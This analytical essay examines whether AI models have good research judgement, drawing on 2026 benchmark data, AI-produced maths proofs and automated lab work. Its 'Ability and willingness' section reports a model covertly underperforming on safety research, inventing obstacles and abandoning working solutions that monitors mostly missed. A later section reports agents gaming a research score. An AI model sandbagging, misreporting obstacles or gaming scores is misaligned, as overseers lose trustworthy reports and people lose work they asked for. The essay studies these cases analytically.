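These data are hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. An agent that needs one short correction also counts as a failure in the November figures, even if it saved the researcher most of a day.

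### Is the gap closing?

A gap in time horizons can be converted into a delay. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 (about 4.3 doublings) takes about 16 months, and a factor of 40 to 60 takes 19 to 21 months. So if progress on less convenient work is as fast as on METR's tasks, even Greenblatt's very large gaps amount to a delay of less than two years.

If progress is slower on open-ended work than on checkable work, the delay is longer and the gap widens, even if open-ended work is improving quickly. Suppose time horizons on open-ended work double every 7.2 months, half as fast as on checkable work. Making up a factor of 20 would then take 31 months, and by that time checkable work would have moved much further ahead.

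OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. A doubling every five months is fast, but slower than METR's 3.6 months. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would double in about 13 months, though this comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Greenblatt also thinks that judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general ability. He explains that judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and that pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He thinks a year of unusually fast progress in pretraining could quickly change this.

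Much of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from checkable work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that this applies at least to tasks that are easy to measure. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

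The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best sign of rapid progress elsewhere. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

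This is very hard to reconcile with the view that current methods can't produce good work without an automatic check, but it doesn't show that open-ended work is catching up. Many checkable benchmarks are already close to 100%, so almost any improvement on open-ended work narrows the gap in percentage points. In the time-horizon data, which have no such ceiling, the gap appears to be growing. Another limitation is that the index tests how well an agent carries out a brief from a client who has already decided what is worth making. That decision corresponds to choosing a research problem, and the index doesn't test it.

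All-or-nothing scores can also hide progress for years, as they would have done in the reproduction test with 14 requirements. If a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability, then its chance of meeting all 14 is as follows:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 95% | 49% |

A model could go from 50% to 80% on each requirement and still look almost useless by the stricter measure. A further rise to 95% would then look like a sudden breakthrough. Epoch's finding that no model met its employee standard is therefore compatible with substantial progress towards it.

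Judgement may be improving in the same hidden way. If so, low success rates on long research tasks would be a poor guide to the future. But nobody has a comparable list of requirements for choosing a research programme, so we can't measure partial progress there, and an all-or-nothing score wouldn't show whether there is any.

### Ability and willingness

A low score can also mean that a model isn't trying. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research.

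The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such difference. OpenAI linked the drop to GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. The difference grew during RL. OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The model could have completed more of the items, so its score on the safety version understated its skill by more than a third. The effect may be limited to particular models and subjects, and it can't explain the much larger gaps between kinds of software task. But Greenblatt had already suspected that some apparent stupidity in automated research came from misalignment or badly designed rewards. OpenAI could detect the problem because it had graded items and two versions of the same work to compare. When an agent reports that a new line of research is a dead end, there is usually no second version, so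 a supervisor would have to pursue the idea herself to find out whether the agent had misjudged it or hadn't tried.

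## What do AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about judgement?

A supervisor can seldom tell whether an agent was right to give up on a line of research. A discovery is easier to assess, because the research worked. In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of their ideas succeeded in laboratories. It is harder to establish whose judgement these successes show. Somebody has to choose the question, pick an approach, decide when to drop it and see what matters in the result, and a model may have done only some of this.

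### Who chose the problems?

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and reports special cases of another 27%. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, working with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls the leading systems superhuman at finding such solutions.

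Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%. If most of the results were counterexamples, luck might explain them, since a model could try many constructions until one worked.

But people chose the problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the prompt's instruction to present a full solution even if the problem is open, which gave the model little encouragement to give up.

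OpenAI didn't need to choose problems very carefully either. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI paid about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem it made progress on. At that price a company can try every problem on a list, while a mathematician who spends two years on each one has to choose among them.

Compiling the lists of problems took a lot of human judgement. Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds, sometimes ambiguously. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026), which an automatic checker can't do. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported over 2,600 solutions within days of its launch. But Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more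 than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated questions.

### The choices in one proof

The best-documented case is the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about $2n$ pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Since $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, a grid point has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. If one shrinks the grid until that distance becomes 1, there are about $8n$ pairs. Numbers with more such sums of squares do better still, and give roughly

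$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. The model found arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however large $n$ gets.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain how in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid are numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer systems of this kind, called number fields. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The system behind Erdős's grid has degree two.

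The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger sets of points from it. One of the commentators, Will Sawin, shows that this only gives Erdős's bound again, so anyone who tried it would have had no reason to think that the choice of field mattered. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree. If the degree is $2f$, there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $\frac12B^f$ unit-distance pairs, for constants with $B>A>1$. Therefore

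$$\text{pairs}\ge\tfrac12\,n^{\log B/\log A}$$

and the exponent is a fixed number above 1.

The model made at least two choices that experts had not. It spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The model also treated the high degree of some number fields as a possible source of counterexamples. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using number fields. He thought of letting the degree grow, but this is hard to control and often fails, so he kept the degree bounded and made no progress.

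Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, also gives some evidence about when it changed course. He describes it moving quickly through a vast number of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then working that out methodically. Not all its choices were good, since parts of the proof were more complicated than necessary.

The model may have judged the route better than Tsimerman did, or it may have tried it only because doing so took little time. If such routes have a 2% chance of working, a mathematician who needs three months to explore each one can expect to spend over 12 years per success, while a model that needs three hours can expect to spend 150 hours. The route can therefore be worth trying for the model but not for her, even if they agree exactly about its chances. Bloom similarly argues that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with paths that a person would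 dismiss as not worth the time.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the commentary would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them and they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. In her view, the problem lacked attention from people with the right knowledge, and OpenAI supplied this by running a model on a list of problems.

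### How much judgement does a proof take?

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is about

$$2^k+t$$

because somebody without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is roughly a one-bit hint, though a surprising one. "Generalise the best known construction" is also short. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and that the proof of a related result, on how many different distances a set of points must have, would have needed a much longer one.

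A rough calculation shows how far persistence alone can go. A model that guesses needs about 1,000 attempts to get ten yes-or-no choices all right. For 40 choices it needs about a trillion, which is too many to be practical, whereas a model that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time needs only about 7,500. So if the recent proofs involve long chains of choices, the models must be good at choosing, and training that mostly scored finished work may well have taught them this skill. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics, but its announcement doesn't explain how the model was trained, so outsiders can't tell how much of the skill came from RL.

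The calculation assumes that the model gets feedback on its choices only at the end. Guessing would take far fewer attempts with feedback after every choice, and mathematics is somewhere in between. A model can check a lemma (an intermediate result) as soon as it has a proof, but it may not be clear until much later whether the lemma is useful. Choosing useful lemmas therefore takes judgement about approaches, even though mathematics provides more feedback along the way than most research does.

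Some of that judgement seems to carry across fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it in solving two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". A model that only matched techniques to the subjects where people normally use them would probably have missed the trick.

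These are still successes selected from a larger number of attempts. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that the company released no data on the problems the model failed to solve. Without data on the failures, we can't tell whether the model drops bad approaches sensibly or sometimes uses its whole budget on one.

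### Seeing what matters in a result

A proof can settle a question without adding much to mathematicians' understanding. Bloom thinks the unit distance result did add to it, by showing that number theory is far more relevant to such geometric questions than they had suspected. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, human researchers had adapted the result's central technique to disprove another major conjecture.

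Other results have been less illuminating. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. In the same article, Geordie Williamson compares two results that Alpöge presented. He says the first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (a well-known problem in algebra), showed that mathematicians had been approaching the conjecture wrongly, and they soon understood why. The second, a month later, was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices (grids of 1s and −1s with a special symmetry), with no indication of how anyone had achieved it.

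The results are therefore weak evidence that models can recognise what is important in a proof. They don't show that models can't, because the models were asked for solutions, and a clear explanation would have made no difference if only correctness counted. The same is true of asking good questions. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* believes that current AI could not have come up with compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster, because it wouldn't have known which questions to ask. Nobody has tested this. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions soon.

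### Machine learning research with a score

Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23%. The agents had no proof checker, only a score that people had designed. The study's details show which decisions the agents made well.

The two researchers had spent their seven days tuning four existing methods, whereas the nine agents could propose anything. The agents were good at choosing what to do next. Wen and colleagues found that, without a prescribed workflow, the agents ran quick tests that used little compute to check an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run. Someone weighing the value of information would do the same. The agents also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so the experts' judgement was not very reliable on this problem.

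The agents were worse at choosing where to start. They made much faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. When they picked their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Generating a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents depended on frequent feedback, which they got by submitting results for scoring as often as they liked.

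The agents also raised their scores in ways nobody had intended. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, so people still had to decide which results to trust, which is one of the main parts of scientific judgement.

The best method carried over to new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming worse. One of the top methods was also tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it added half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one idea at that scale and suspect that they applied it badly, so this is weak evidence that the discoveries don't help there.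 It does show that a method can score very well on the problem people set without solving the one they had in mind.

### Hypotheses tested in a laboratory

Laboratory tests are slower and more expensive than checks in mathematics. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test settles only part of the question.

A chemistry project in October 2026 came fairly close to letting a model choose. Google's Gemini 4 Argon worked with Maria, a system that runs Molecule.one's automated laboratory. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) reports that researchers asked for a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the parts on either side with a carbon–carbon bond, a change that is useful in making drugs. The AI systems proposed a reaction within three days, and later planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists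 checked and adjusted the plan.

Most of the first experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed beforehand. But one experiment without one of those materials worked, and the chemists and the AI designed a new round around it, in which 37 of 96 attempts produced the intended compound. Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026) says the project eventually made 52 compounds.

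The two reports differ on how much the AI chose. Inc. Russia says the researchers let it pick a promising direction, while RBC-Ukraine says they set the goal and it found the reaction. In both accounts, the model chose an approach that nobody had given it, and an experiment confirmed that it worked. The recovery from failure was a joint effort, so it is weaker evidence about the model's own judgement, but any such recovery is unusual. According to *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), the first studies of such agents tested their designs only once, at the end, so the agents could not learn from a bad result.

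In other projects, people made more of the choices. Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some worked on cancer cells in the laboratory. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided the work and decided which candidates to test first. If a system proposes 30 drugs and experts choose the five most promising to test, a success may be due as much to the experts' choice as to the system's proposals.

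At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an automated system produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and researchers chose which ones robots would test. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the tests revealed several little-studied interactions. However, the hypotheses came mainly from a program that searches for logical rules, and a language model helped design the experiments afterwards. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether deep learning produces good hypotheses.

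Even a successful experiment leaves part of the judgement unchecked. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an assay shows whether a result occurred, but doesn't test the model's explanation of why. A drug may kill cancer cells for a very different reason from the one the model gave. If training rewarded only the outcome, the model would be fully rewarded despite its wrong theory, and might do badly on the next drug it chose for the same reason.

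Some research has no decisive check of either kind. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper proposing a new approach to quantum gravity, which he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that his model reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Matching known formulas is a useful test, but many approaches to quantum gravity pass some tests of this kind, and physicists have argued for decades about which deserve more work.
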